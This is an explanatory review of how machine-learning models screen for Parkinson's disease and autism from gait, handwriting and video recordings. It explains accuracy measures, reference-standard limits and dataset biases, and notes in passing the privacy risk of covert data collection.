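# Detecting Parkinson's disease and autism from gait, handwriting, mouse movement and home video: accuracy and misuse risks

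## What are these models trying to detect, and how is their accuracy measured?

Parkinson's disease is a progressive brain disease that makes people slow and stiff and often gives them a tremor. Autism is a developmental condition, present from early childhood, that affects how a person communicates and behaves. Doctors diagnose both mainly by watching people and asking questions, because no routine blood test is conclusive for either. Cameras and sensors can often record what doctors see, so researchers have trained machine-learning models to identify people with these conditions from how they walk, write, move a mouse or behave in a short video.

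These models are usually meant for screening, which means testing people without a diagnosis to decide who should have a full assessment. Screening does not itself diagnose anyone. It could bring people to a specialist sooner, but websites, employers and interview software collect much the same signals, and someone could run a similar model on that data without the person's knowledge. How much either possibility matters depends on how well the models work. Judging that from a figure such as "95% accurate" requires knowing whom the researchers tested and what they checked the model's output against.

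### Parkinson's disease and the limits of its diagnosis

Parkinson's destroys nerve cells that produce dopamine, a chemical the brain needs to start and scale movements. Every diagnosis requires bradykinesia, or slowness. *Definition and diagnosis of Parkinson's disease* (Hopfner, Höglinger and colleagues, 2024), a German neurology guideline, defines it as a slowing in both starting and carrying out movements. In Parkinson's, repeated movements also tend to shrink or slow as they continue, so neurologists ask patients to tap finger and thumb together many times.

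Besides slowness, the patient must have rigidity or a rest tremor. Rigidity is resistance the examiner feels when moving the patient's relaxed joints, whatever the speed. A rest tremor is shaking at 4 to 6 cycles per second in a fully relaxed limb, and it lessens when the limb moves. Poor balance usually appears late and is no longer a core sign in the diagnostic criteria.

These signs appear in everyday activities. UMass Memorial Health's *Common Symptoms of Parkinson Disease* mentions handwriting that gets shakier and smaller across the page. The US National Institutes of Health's archived page *Parkinson's Disease* describes small, quick steps, reduced arm swing and symptoms that often begin on one side of the body. Typing also gets slower and harder, according to Health in Aging's *Parkinson's Disease*.

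Neurologists now mostly use criteria that the Movement Disorder Society published in 2015. Once slowness and one of the other two signs are present, the doctor looks for features that rule Parkinson's out, "red flags" that count against it, and supporting evidence. Supporting evidence includes a poor sense of smell and an improvement of more than 30% on a standard movement scale after a dose of levodopa, the main Parkinson's drug. Two supporting features with no red flags make the diagnosis "clinically established". A "probable" diagnosis allows up to two red flags, each offset by a supporting feature.

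Only an autopsy can conclusively check a diagnosis of Parkinson's. A pathologist looks in the brain for Lewy bodies, the clumps of protein that mark the disease. Judged against autopsy, doctors' diagnoses are rather inaccurate at first and much more accurate later. Urso, Giannoni-Luza and colleagues (2026), in an abstract in *ePoster*, pooled twelve autopsy studies with 9,659 participants. At the first assessment, doctors recognised 57% of the people who had Parkinson's and correctly ruled it out in 76% of those who did not. By the last diagnosis before death, these figures had risen to 87% and 89%. An Arizona study that Hopfner and colleagues describe also found that diagnoses were more accurate later in the illness. Among patients with classic signs and a good response to levodopa, autopsy confirmed the diagnosis in 53% of those who had been ill for less than five years and 88% of those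 who had been ill for longer.

Doctors also sometimes change a Parkinson's diagnosis while the patient is alive. *Stability and Accuracy of a Diagnosis of Parkinson Disease Over 10 Years*, a study of 1,626 people in Finland, reports that 13.3% of the diagnoses later needed revision, half of them within about two years.

All this limits what a test of a screening model can show. To score a model, researchers compare its output with a reference diagnosis, called the reference standard. Waiting for autopsies is rarely practical, so they use a doctor's opinion. Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026), in *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers*, reviewed 264 studies and looked for a diagnosis by a neurologist using established criteria. They excluded studies that relied on patients' own reports of their diagnosis, but kept some popular public datasets whose documentation leaves the source of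 the diagnosis unclear. If one label in ten is wrong, a model that detects the disease perfectly will appear to be 90% accurate, and a model that scores 100% will be reproducing the doctors' mistakes.

The ceiling matters less for some tasks than for others, because people wrongly diagnosed with Parkinson's are rarely healthy. Wu, du Toit and colleagues (2026), in *Pathology and Genetics in a Global Cohort of Parkinsonian Disorders*, examined records of 3,353 brain donors. Of the 1,171 diagnosed with Parkinson's without dementia, 90.4% had Lewy body disease as their main pathology. They had been ill for 15 years on average, so their doctors had had a long time to reach the right diagnosis. Most of the rest had another brain disease that also makes people slow and stiff, such as progressive supranuclear palsy or multiple system atrophy. Pathologists classed only eight of the 1,171 brains as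 normal.

A model that separates "Parkinson's patients" from healthy volunteers is probably detecting parkinsonism, the wider family of disorders that make movement slow and stiff. Wrong labels within that family have little effect on such a model, but they can harm one meant to distinguish Parkinson's from disorders that resemble it.

Old age also makes patients and healthy people harder to tell apart. In *Parkinsonian signs and cognitive trajectories in older adults*, a study of 398 people aged 80 and over, 23.6% met the criteria for parkinsonism and another 54.5% had milder signs. Any group of elderly "healthy" controls is therefore likely to include people who move much as patients do.

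### Autism and the wait for an assessment

No physical test can confirm autism the way an autopsy can confirm Parkinson's disease. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, defines autism entirely by behaviour. A person must have persistent difficulties in social communication and interaction, along with restricted or repetitive behaviour, interests or responses to sensation. These must begin early in development and affect daily life. A clinician takes a history from the parents and observes the child, often with the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS-2), in which a trained examiner sets up standard play and conversation and scores the child's behaviour.

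Clinicians' judgement is the final standard for diagnosing autism, so a model's accuracy can only mean agreement with them. That accuracy is only as reliable as their assessments, which vary. Britain's independent Fonagy review reported "strong concerns about consistency and quality" in private providers' assessments, according to The Lowdown's *Stronger controls on private providers of autism and ADHD services needed* (2026).

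Good assessments are slow, which is the main argument for automating part of the work. *Families' and clinicians' experiences with telehealth assessments for autism* cites long appointments and the extensive, costly training that the ADOS-2 requires, and puts the average age at diagnosis at about five years. NHS figures for June 2026 show 294,792 patients with an open referral for suspected autism. About nine in ten had waited longer than the recommended 13 weeks, according to the National Autistic Society's *Autism assessment waiting times* (2026). In *Waiting Times and Influencing Factors in Children and Adults Undergoing Assessment*, Maciver, Singh Roy and colleagues (2025) reviewed 408 completed assessments for autism, ADHD and similar conditions in Scotland and found a median wait of 525 days for children. *How can we improve the timeliness and quality of diagnostic assessment* reports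 delays in the United States, Canada, other European countries and parts of Asia as well, and warns that children without a diagnosis may struggle at school or develop mental health problems.

A cheap screen based on home video might help a clinic decide which children to see first. It would not shorten the assessment, and it would make the queue longer if it flagged too many children.

### From a recording to a verdict

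Most of the models follow the same basic procedure, whatever the signal. *AI Video Analysis in Parkinson's Disease* describes how software analyzes video of the finger-tapping test, for example. A program first locates landmarks on the hand in every frame, such as the tips of the thumb and index finger. The distance between the two tips, plotted frame by frame, gives a curve that rises and falls with each tap. The program then calculates features from the curve: the speed and width of the taps, the regularity of the intervals between them, and the rate at which the taps shrink from first to last. Neurologists watch for this shrinkage, which the program expresses as the slope of a line.

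The features go into a classifier, a formula whose parameters the researchers fit to examples that already have a diagnosis. One common type, the support vector machine, finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. In deep learning, researchers skip the hand-made features and feed the raw signal or image into a neural network, and the fitting process determines which patterns to use. This can reveal signs nobody thought to measure, but it can also pick up differences unrelated to the condition, and it makes the result harder to explain.

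These models usually produce a score, for example between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a person is flagged. A lower threshold catches more people who have the condition but also flags more who do not. The recordings alone cannot determine the right threshold, because it depends on whether it is worse to miss someone who has the condition or to flag someone who does not.

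A flexible model can fit its training examples almost perfectly and still fail on other people, so researchers hold back some data for testing. When they have few participants, they often use cross-validation instead. In the ten-fold version, they divide the data into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, repeat until each part has been tested once, and average the results. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of machine learning for computer-aided diagnosis of Parkinson’s disease*, found that 9 of the 17 gait studies they reviewed used this method. The average is trustworthy only if all of a person's recordings stay on the same side of each split. Even then, it is not external validation, which requires testing on people from a different cohort, site or dataset.

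### Reading the numbers

Every common measure of accuracy is calculated from the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. *Validating the Accuracy of Parkinson's Disease Clinical Diagnosis* (di Biase, Pecoraro and Di Lazzaro, 2025) provides these counts from British brain banks, with the diagnosis made in life as the test and the autopsy as the reference standard. In a study of a screening model, the test would be the model's flag and the reference standard would be the diagnosis.

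| | Parkinson's at autopsy | No Parkinson's at autopsy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's diagnosed in life | 852 (true positives) | 196 (false positives) | 1,048 |
| Considered healthy in life | 11 (false negatives) | 1,231 (true negatives) | 1,242 |
| Total | 863 | 1,427 | 2,290 |

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags: 852 of 863, or 98.7%.
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears: 1,231 of 1,427, or 86.3%.
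- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: 852 plus 1,231, out of 2,290, or 91.0%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition: 852 of 1,048, or 81.3%.

Accuracy, which papers often report in their abstracts, is the least informative of the four measures. A test that called all 2,290 people healthy would miss every case of Parkinson's and still be 62% accurate, because 1,427 of them did not have it. Positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is in the group. More than a third of the people in this table had Parkinson's, so the 81.3% would be lower in the general population, where Parkinson's is much less common.

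All four measures change with the threshold. The AUC, or area under the curve, does not, because it measures only how well the scores rank people. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no verdict like a doctor's, ties count as half, and the AUC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity. Here that is (0.987 + 0.863) / 2 = 0.925, the figure that di Biase and colleagues report. A high AUC shows that a usable threshold may exist, but it doesn't show that anyone has found one.

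A sensitivity of 98.7% looks suspiciously high next to the 87% that Urso and colleagues found even for late diagnoses. The table includes only people diagnosed with Parkinson's and people considered healthy, so it leaves out a man whose Parkinson's was mistaken for Alzheimer's disease. Di Biase and colleagues also did the comparison starting from the autopsies. Of 993 people whose brains showed Parkinson's, 151 had never received the diagnosis, and sensitivity dropped to 84.8%. Specificity rose to 99.6% because the comparison group now consisted only of people with no brain abnormality. The records came from the same network of brain banks, and the choice of participants was enough to move both figures by more than ten points. A screening study that compares clear-cut patients with healthy volunteers can overstate its model's accuracy in the same way.

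The choice of reference standard can make accuracy figures just as misleading. Pinto Neto and Pinho found a median accuracy of 95.3% for the best model in each study, across the 252 studies that reported accuracy. They put the accuracy of specialists' diagnoses at only about 80 to 84%. But the models were tested on whether they agreed with doctors' diagnoses, often in comparisons with healthy people, while the specialists' diagnoses were tested against stricter checks, mainly autopsies, in patients whose diseases resemble one another. The figures therefore don't show that the models are more accurate than specialists.

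### Tests and passive data

In an active test, such as tapping fingers for a camera or drawing a spiral on a tablet, the person knowingly follows instructions to do a task designed to bring out a sign of the condition. Passive data come from ordinary activity, when the person isn't knowingly taking a test. Examples include the rhythm of keystrokes in an email, the path of a pointer across a web page and the movements of a face in a recorded interview.

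Active tests are easier for engineers to work with because everyone does the same task, often on the same device, so differences between people are easier to see. Passive data are harder to interpret, since a pointer may move slowly because of a stiff hand, a bad mouse or a dull web page. But passive data are easy to collect in large amounts and can cover months of someone's life, while a clinic visit covers minutes. This makes them attractive for detecting a disease that develops gradually over years. Passive collection also makes covert use possible, because the person doesn't have to cooperate or even know about it.

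A model's accuracy on movements recorded during an instructed test is weak evidence of its accuracy on movements recorded in everyday life. Walking can supply both kinds of data, for example when a patient walks down a clinic corridor on instruction and later crosses a shop floor in view of a security camera.

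## What can the way a person walks reveal?

Pressure-sensing insoles in clinics, motion sensors strapped to the body and security cameras in shops can all record walking, but they measure different things. An insole measures how hard each part of the foot presses on the ground and times every footfall precisely, but someone has to put it in the walker's shoe. Motion sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and one on the wrist can pick up arm swing, which an insole cannot. Smartwatches contain similar sensors. Hizeh, Chighri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-AI-Robot Collaboration*, list gait speed, step length and symmetry among the things such sensors can measure.

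Pose-estimation software locates a person's joints in each frame of a video and tracks them through the recording. Farfoura, Alkhatib and Connie (2026) warn in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Transparent Parkinson’s Disease Screening* that poor lighting and blocked views easily disrupt these systems. Even so, a camera is the instrument best suited to covert use, because people don't have to wear, carry or touch anything.

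### Which features change in Parkinson's disease

Shorter strides, measured from one heel strike to the next by the same foot, are the best-established difference. *Gait parameters of Parkinson's disease compared with healthy controls* (Zanardi, da Silva and colleagues, 2021) pooled 72 studies with 3,027 participants, about half of whom had Parkinson's. Patients' strides were about 16 centimetres shorter on average, and their cadence was less than two steps per minute higher, according to *Does Impaired Plantar Cutaneous Vibration Perception Contribute to Axial Motor Symptoms*, which cites the results. These patients had taken their medication, whereas the people a screening tool should find are untreated but also earlier in the disease, so the average may not describe them.

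Two groups can differ clearly on average and still overlap a lot. In *Gait analysis in the early stage of Parkinson's disease*, 63 patients had an average stride of 0.89 metres (standard deviation 0.23), against 1.10 metres (standard deviation 0.15) for 65 healthy people. If stride lengths follow a bell curve in each group, a randomly chosen patient would take shorter strides than a randomly chosen healthy person about 78% of the time, which means stride length alone would have an AUC of about 0.78. The AUC would be lower if the comparison group included people who take short strides because of arthritis or a bad back.

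Evidence for the other features is more mixed. The early-stage patients spent more of the walking cycle with both feet on the ground (double support) than healthy people, and took longer to turn (1.6 seconds against 1.0). But *Decrease in walking ability with increased functional connectivity between multiple brain areas* found double support of about 21% in 30 patients and 20% in 22 controls, a difference that could easily be chance. The results for cadence also differ between the two studies. It was lower in the early-stage patients but almost identical in the other study's two groups.

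Variability is how much one stride differs from the next. Researchers usually express it as a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. *Gait in Parkinson's Disease* (Hausdorff, 2008) gives an example based on swing time, the time a foot spends in the air. One patient's swing times varied by 2.7% and one healthy person's by 1.3%. The difference was much easier to see when both counted down in sevens while walking, because the patient's figure rose to 6.5% and the healthy person's stayed about the same, at 1.2%.

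These differences are tiny. For a swing of 0.4 seconds, 2.7% is about 11 milliseconds, and the insoles took a reading only every 10 milliseconds. A model needs many strides to estimate variability reasonably well. Group comparisons also don't always find a difference in variability. *Stage-specific efficacy of pharmacological interventions on gait impairments in Parkinson's disease* found that 60 patients took much shorter strides than 30 healthy people, but the patients' stride length was not significantly more variable.

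Parkinson's often begins on one side of the body, so one arm may swing less than the other, or one foot may spend less time in the air. Insoles can measure the time each foot spends in the air, but not arm swing.

### One recording, step by step

Much of the research on classifying gait uses the same recordings, which Hausdorff published on PhysioNet, a website for sharing medical data. They come from 93 people with Parkinson's and 73 healthy people who walked on level ground at their usual pace for about two minutes. Eight sensors under each foot measured force 100 times a second. According to PhysioNet's *Gait in Parkinson's Disease 1.0.0*, each line of a file contains the time, the 16 forces and a total for each foot.

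Gülez, Güneş and Kocabıçak (2026), in *LLM-Guided Adaptive Cost Calibration in Active Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biosignals*, reduced each person's first walk to a dozen numbers:

1. They found the footfalls. When the total force under a foot rose above 20 newtons, roughly the weight of a two-litre bottle of water, they recorded a heel strike. When it fell below that level, the foot had left the ground.
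2. They calculated the times between these events, which gave the length in seconds of each stride, each swing and each stance (the time a foot spends on the ground). They discarded implausible values, such as strides shorter than 0.6 seconds or longer than 2.5.
3. They summarised the walk in 12 features: cadence, the difference in swing time between the feet, the average stride, swing and stance times for each foot, and the variability of stride and swing times for each foot.
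4. They put the features on a common scale and trained a support vector machine on 70% of the people. They tested it on the other 30%, and repeated the whole procedure with 60 different divisions.

The model's 12 features do not include stride length, the best-established sign of Parkinson's disease, because the force recordings measure times but not distances. The model's AUC was about 0.79, and its sensitivity and specificity averaged 71.6%.

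Farfoura and colleagues used deep learning, which skips the first three steps. They cut the same recordings into overlapping 1.28-second windows, each long enough for one or two walking cycles, and fed the 16 force curves directly into a neural network. The network estimated the probability of Parkinson's for each window, and the average across all windows was the score for the whole walk. They reported an AUC of 0.916, a sensitivity of 91.3% and a specificity of 67.1%.

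That result may be affected by a counting error. Farfoura and colleagues describe the dataset as 306 subjects, as does *Detecting Parkinson's Disease through Gait Measures Using Machine Learning*, but only 166 people took part. *Efficient quantification of Parkinson's disease severity using augmented time-series data* gives 306 as the number of walks, 214 by patients and 92 by healthy people, which matches the file list on PhysioNet. Some patients have seven recordings, while most healthy people have one. Farfoura and colleagues kept all windows from one "subject" in either the training set or the test set. But if they counted each walk as a subject, the network could have been trained on one of a patient's walks and tested on another.

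### The pooled results and their weaknesses

Gorce and Jacquier-Bret (2026), in *Current Trends in AI Gait Analysis*, pooled 12 studies that used only the PhysioNet recordings and together tested 176 algorithms. Pooled accuracy was 96.4%, sensitivity was 94.0% and specificity was 97.7%.

The studies separated patients from healthy people and also sorted patients by the Hoehn and Yahr scale, which runs from stage 1 to stage 5. At stage 1, signs appear on one side of the body. At stage 2, both sides are affected but balance is normal. At stage 2.5, people are unsteady but recover when a doctor pulls them backwards, and at stage 3 their balance reflexes are impaired. At stage 5, they need a wheelchair or are confined to bed.

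| Group | People in the dataset | Pooled accuracy | Pooled sensitivity | Pooled specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 73 | 97.3% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| Stage 2 | 56 | 95.9% | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Stage 2.5 | 27 | 95.9% | 90.0% | 97.8% |
| Stage 3 | 10 | 96.7% | 92.1% | 98.2% |

Sensitivity here appears to mean the share of each group that the algorithms placed in that group, so the 97.3% in the first row is the share of healthy people recognised as healthy. Gorce and Jacquier-Bret conclude that sensitivity falls as symptoms advance. The table supports that only loosely, since the lowest figure is for stage 2.5, and with ten people at stage 3, each person changes that stage's figure by ten percentage points. The 96.7% accuracy for stage 3 is only slightly above the 94% (156 of 166 people) that an algorithm would achieve by never assigning anyone to stage 3.

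The dataset contains nobody at stage 1, so these studies cannot show whether a screening tool would recognise people with early, one-sided signs, for whom it would be most useful.

Gorce and Jacquier-Bret rated all 12 studies at high risk of bias on a standard checklist for prediction studies. Some did not clearly explain how they had divided the data, and none had tested its model on people from another dataset. A statistical test also pointed to publication bias, or to some other tendency for less precise studies to report better results. Gorce and Jacquier-Bret graded the evidence on accuracy, sensitivity and specificity as "very low" and called the results "probably overestimated".

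### When a literature rests on one dataset

Gorce and Jacquier-Bret attributed 79% of the variation in accuracy between results to real differences between the analyses rather than chance, although they had expected a single shared dataset to make the results more consistent. Since the walkers were the same every time, the variation must come largely from researchers' choices, such as the features, the length of the windows and the way they split the data. When many teams try many such choices on the same 166 people and publish their best results, some of the improvement will be luck.

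Pooling cannot remove that luck, and it makes the results look more precise than they are. The 95% confidence interval around the pooled accuracy runs from 95.9% to 96.9%. A single test on 166 people with 96.4% accuracy would have a margin of error of nearly three points either way, and running 176 algorithms on the same people does not make the sample larger. Gorce and Jacquier-Bret recognised that the algorithms' results were not independent and repeated the analysis with only the best from each study, which raised the pooled accuracy by another 1.6 points.

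Any flaw in the dataset also affects every study that uses it. Hausdorff gives an average age of 66.3 years for both patients and healthy people. But Gorce and Jacquier-Bret's breakdown by source shows that in one of the three original studies, the healthy people were 39 on average and the patients 67. Averaged over all three studies, their figures would make the healthy group about 11 years younger than the patients. The two accounts conflict, and if Gorce and Jacquier-Bret's is right, some of the published models have partly learned to recognise young people.

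Other researchers who tried to repeat the analysis or make it stricter got lower figures. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 17 gait papers, 11 of which used this dataset. They reran one published model with its authors' code and got much worse results, especially in specificity. They suspect the published description left out some of the model's settings.

| Analysis of the PhysioNet recordings | Sensitivity | Specificity | Overall |
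|---|---|---|---|
| Gorce and Jacquier-Bret, pooled | 94.0% | 97.7% | accuracy 96.4% |
| Published model, original figures | 98.1% | 86.8% | accuracy 95.2% |
| Same model, rerun by Zhang and colleagues | 94.0% | 68.2% | accuracy 87.1% |
| Farfoura and colleagues | 91.3% | 67.1% | AUC 0.916 |
| Gülez and colleagues, trained on half the labels | 76.3% | 63.9% | AUC about 0.79 with all labels |

The last three rows come from quite different models, but each model wrongly flagged about a third of healthy people. That error rate is probably a better guide to what these recordings can support than the pooled 97.7%, which also comes from a different task, sorting people into four groups.

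Gülez and colleagues trained gait models on two of the three studies in the PhysioNet recordings, all from the same Tel Aviv hospital, and tested them on the third. When the third was a study of treadmill walking, the standard model missed 53% of the patients. Part of the reason may be that these patients were less ill (none was at stage 3, and 29 of the 35 were at stage 2), but a screening tool has to catch mild cases. The result casts doubt on Zhang and colleagues' expectation that gait models will work well in new places because people in different countries walk alike.

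### Newer recordings and video

Researchers have had few other datasets on which to test a model. *Deep Convolutional Neural Network-Based Detection of Gait Abnormalities in Parkinson’s Disease* used a public one that covers 29 people, seven of whom have Parkinson's.

In February 2026, Anderson, Eguren and colleagues published a much richer dataset, *WearGait-PD*. It covers 100 patients with Parkinson's and 85 people without it, recorded at two Johns Hopkins sites and a veterans' hospital in Seattle. Each participant wore 13 motion sensors, from the forehead to the feet, and insoles with 16 pressure sensors each. Two cameras filmed them walking along a 16-foot mat with more than 18,000 pressure sensors. Participants walked at their own pace, hurried, turned, walked heel to toe, got up from a chair, passed through a mock doorway and took a longer walk through the building's corridors. Researchers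 can check the wearable sensors' readings against the mat's.

The comparison group is also more realistic than most because Anderson and colleagues did not exclude people with mild movement problems such as essential tremor, a common cause of shaking that can resemble Parkinson's. Reviewers who watched the videos marked 263 staggers among the patients and 204 in the comparison group, so an algorithm that treated a stagger as a sign of Parkinson's would often be wrong.

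The patients averaged 67 years old and the comparison group 74, although the dataset's title calls the groups age-matched. *Multi-Task Wearable Parkinson’s Disease Detection with a Pretrained Spatio-Temporal Graph Encoder*, which used 181 of the participants, flags this gap as a possible source of error. Older people tend to walk more slowly, so the gap could hide some effects of the disease, but a model could also learn to associate signs of greater age with health.

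Having data from three sites does not show how well a model will work elsewhere, either. In *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization*, Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026) found that gait data gave an AUC of 0.882 across all sites but only 0.668 within the one site that had recorded both groups. Predicting from the site alone, without any gait data, gave 0.955.

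Video studies have reported high accuracies in very small groups. Gorce and Jacquier-Bret cite one with 13 patients and 13 healthy people, whose measures of performance ranged from 85% to 100%. With 26 people, one mistake changes accuracy by almost four percentage points. Another study used the Kinect, a depth-sensing camera, on 16 patients and 14 healthy people, and its results ranged from 70% to 95%. Hizeh and colleagues describe an earlier Kinect study of 19 patients and 8 healthy people that could distinguish the groups but was not sensitive enough to detect small changes due to medication. Its participants stood up from a chair, walked, turned round and sat down again. Security cameras film people who have not been asked to perform these movements, and may record only a few steps from an awkward angle.

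### Gait in autism

Studies of autistic people's gait are smaller and agree less. *Gait Deviations in Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders*, a review of research up to 2015, found 11 studies of children and teenagers aged 4 to 18. Ten measured step or stride length, of which five found that autistic participants took shorter steps or strides and five found no significant difference. This makes step length an even worse basis for judging whether someone is autistic than the better-established sign is for judging whether someone has Parkinson's.

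Some of the disagreement may come from who took part. *Gait analysis of teenagers and young adults diagnosed with autism* (Weiss, Moran and colleagues, 2013) compared university students with nine people of similar age who had severe autism and severe difficulty with speech. The groups differed widely on many measures, but they also differed in ways other than autism, including how easily they could follow a researcher's instructions. Results from nine people with such severe difficulties are also weak evidence about the many autistic people who speak fluently.

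*A Comparative Evaluation of Gait* (Dufek, Eggleston and colleagues, 2017) made a closer comparison, pairing autistic children aged 5 to 12 with typically developing children of the same age and gender. It found many differences in how the legs moved. It also compared several measurements at each of 101 points in the walking cycle. With so many comparisons, some differences will appear by chance, so their number is weak evidence unless the same differences appear in other children.

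*Gait variability development in autistic individuals across childhood and adulthood* (Shafer, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the most carefully matched groups. It compared 60 autistic people aged 4 to 35 with 53 non-autistic people of similar age, sex and non-verbal IQ, and found differences on seven measures of how much a person's walking varies from stride to stride. Matching for age is essential because young children's walking is irregular and becomes steadier as they grow. A model trained on badly matched groups could wrongly classify a young child as autistic.

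These findings describe group averages, and a significant difference between groups does not give a sensitivity or specificity. Measuring those would require setting a threshold and testing it on new people. The comparison groups also included only healthy, typically developing or neurotypical people. Other developmental conditions affect movement too, most obviously developmental coordination disorder, whose main feature is clumsiness. A clinic deciding which children to assess for autism needs to distinguish autism from these conditions, and a comparison with typically developing children cannot show whether gait would help.

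## What can handwriting and drawing reveal?

The slow, shrinking movements of Parkinson's disease also affect handwriting, producing small script that doctors call micrographia. Because writing requires fine control of speed, timing and pressure, Gorce and Jacquier-Bret (2026) suggest in *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence for Parkinson's Disease Detection* that it can reveal the disease even when a patient's movement problems are fairly mild.

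In an early test, Rosenblum, Samuel and colleagues (2013), in *Handwriting as an objective tool for Parkinson’s disease diagnosis*, asked 20 patients and 20 matched healthy people to write their names and copy an address. A tablet under the paper measured the size, duration, speed and pressure of their pen strokes. Pereira, Pereira and colleagues (2016) report in *A new computer vision-based approach to aid the diagnosis of Parkinson’s disease* that these measurements classified 39 of the 40 people correctly. People also write their names and addresses on application forms, but a paper form preserves only the shape of the writing, not its timing.

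### Finished images and recorded movements

Researchers call the analysis of a finished page "offline" and the analysis of a recorded pen movement "online". Offline analysis needs only a scan or a photograph, from which a program can measure letter size or the wobble in a line. It also works on existing writing tests, which most hospitals and clinics have only on paper, according to Pereira and colleagues. But it can miss differences in speed, because two spirals can look alike even if one took five seconds to draw and the other took twenty.

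A digitising tablet captures that difference. It records the pen's position, pressure and angle every 5 or 10 milliseconds, according to *Tools and Methods for Diagnosing Developmental Dysgraphia in the Digital Age*. Researchers usually fix paper to the tablet and provide an ink pen, because a smooth screen changes how people write.

Some tablets can also track the pen up to two centimetres above the surface, including as it moves between strokes. This in-air movement may be more informative than movement on the surface. Pereira and colleagues cite an earlier study of people writing a sentence, in which in-air movement gave an accuracy of 84% and movement on the surface gave 78%.

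### One spiral, step by step

All 30 studies in Gorce and Jacquier-Bret's review used spirals. The usual shape is an Archimedean spiral, whose turns are evenly spaced, so any departure from it is easy to measure. A program can turn one drawing into a score as follows:

1. The tablet records the pen. In a widely used Czech dataset called PaHaW, it took 150 readings a second of the pen's position, pressure and tilt, and of whether the pen was touching the paper. A ten-second spiral would produce 1,500 readings.
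2. The program separates the readings taken on the paper from those taken in the air.
3. It calculates speed from the distance between successive readings. If they are 0.2 millimetres apart, the pen is moving at 0.2 × 150 = 30 millimetres a second. Changes in speed give the acceleration, and changes in acceleration give the jerk, which is high when a movement is uneven.
4. It measures the shape. At each point, the radius is the distance from the centre of the spiral to the line. The program compares the radius of the drawn line, *r*, with that of the printed template, *t*, at *n* points. One common summary is the root mean square difference, √[(1/*n*) Σ(*r* − *t*)²]. If the line is 2 millimetres outside the template half the time and 2 millimetres inside it the other half, the average difference is zero but the root mean square is 2 millimetres.
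5. It estimates tremor from how much the radius changes between nearby points.
6. It puts all these features on a common scale and feeds them to a classifier, which produces the score.

Pereira and colleagues worked from scans, so they had no measurements of speed or pressure. Their program used colour to separate the handwriting from the printed template, thinned both to a line, and compared them along 360 rays from the centre. It calculated nine features, including the number of times the drawn line crossed the template. The classifiers recognised about 67% of cases. The main difficulty was with early-stage patients, who could draw nearly perfect shapes.

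Deep-learning models work directly from the image of the spiral or from the pen's readings.

### HandPD, NewHandPD and PaHaW

Most of the research relies on three small public datasets. HandPD and NewHandPD come from São Paulo State University in Brazil, and PaHaW comes from a hospital in Brno, Czech Republic.

| Dataset | Patients | Healthy people | Tasks for each person | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
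| HandPD | 74 | 18 | 4 spirals, 4 meanders | Scanned images |
| NewHandPD | 31 | 35 | 4 spirals, 4 meanders, 2 circles (one in the air), 2 tests of rapid alternating hand movements | 9 images, 12 recordings from a sensor pen |
| PaHaW | 37 | 38 | 1 spiral, 7 writing tasks | Tablet recordings |

A meander is a spiral-like path with square corners. *Parkinson Disease Detection Based on In-air Dynamics Feature Extraction and Selection* (2024) describes PaHaW's writing tasks, which range from a repeated letter "l" to a Czech sentence.

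The patients and healthy people in HandPD are badly matched by sex and age. The patients include 59 men and 15 women, while the healthy group has 6 men and 12 women. Someone who ignored the drawings and called every man a patient and every woman healthy would be right about 71 of the 92 people, or 77%. That rule would correctly classify 80% of the patients and 67% of the healthy people. The average of those two rates is 73%, which is still higher than the 67% that Pereira and colleagues achieved. Pereira and colleagues also call the dataset "not age-biased", although the patients were 59 on average and the healthy people 44. If age or sex affects how people draw, a model could use those differences instead of signs of Parkinson's.

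HandPD may also contain fewer than 92 people. Zhang and colleagues report 373 images from 37 patients and 18 healthy people, whereas Pereira and colleagues report 368 spirals from 74 patients and the same 18 healthy people. They may be describing different versions of the dataset. But São Paulo State University's *Welcome to the HandPD dataset* warns that one person can have more than one exam number, so some patients may appear twice.

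The sexes are much better balanced in BDALab's *Parkinson's Disease Handwriting Database (PaHaW)*, which lists 19 men and 18 women among the patients and 20 men and 18 women among the controls. It also describes the groups as matched for age, and *Comparison of One- Two- and Three- Dimensional CNN models for Drawing-Test-Based Diagnostics* (2023) reports no significant age difference. But *An improved sex specific and age dependent classification model for Parkinson's diagnosis* (2019) gives average ages of 69.3 for the patients and 62.4 for the controls. Given the spread of ages it reports, a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in a hundred times.

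### What the pooled results are worth

Gorce and Jacquier-Bret, who also pooled the gait studies, searched for deep-learning studies of handwriting and drawing in July 2026. Pooled accuracy was 93.2%, sensitivity 93.9% and specificity 91.6%. The specificity contradicts their claim in the abstract that performance "exceeded 92%" on all measures. Precision (positive predictive value) was 95.8%, but this depends heavily on the large share of patients in the datasets. In HandPD, labelling everyone a patient would give a precision of 80%.

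Results varied with the task:

| Task | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several tasks combined | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.6% |
| Spiral | 93.0% | 93.1% | 92.4% |
| Meander | 92.4% | 93.9% | 89.8% |
| Handwriting | 88.9% | 94.4% | not pooled |
| Wave | 87.9% | 89.7% | not pooled |
| Circle | 84.9% | 87.1% | 76.0% |

Combining tasks may help because each one tests a different aspect of movement. But the table is poor evidence for ranking the tasks, because its rows come from different studies and datasets. Even within a row, fewer studies reported sensitivity or specificity than accuracy.

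Results also varied with the method of testing. Studies that used cross-validation had a pooled accuracy of 95.9% and a specificity of 95.6%, while those that held back one part of the data for testing had an accuracy of 93.4% and a specificity of 89.6%. Cross-validation leaves more data for training, which could explain some of the gap, but it does not make a model more likely to work on new people.

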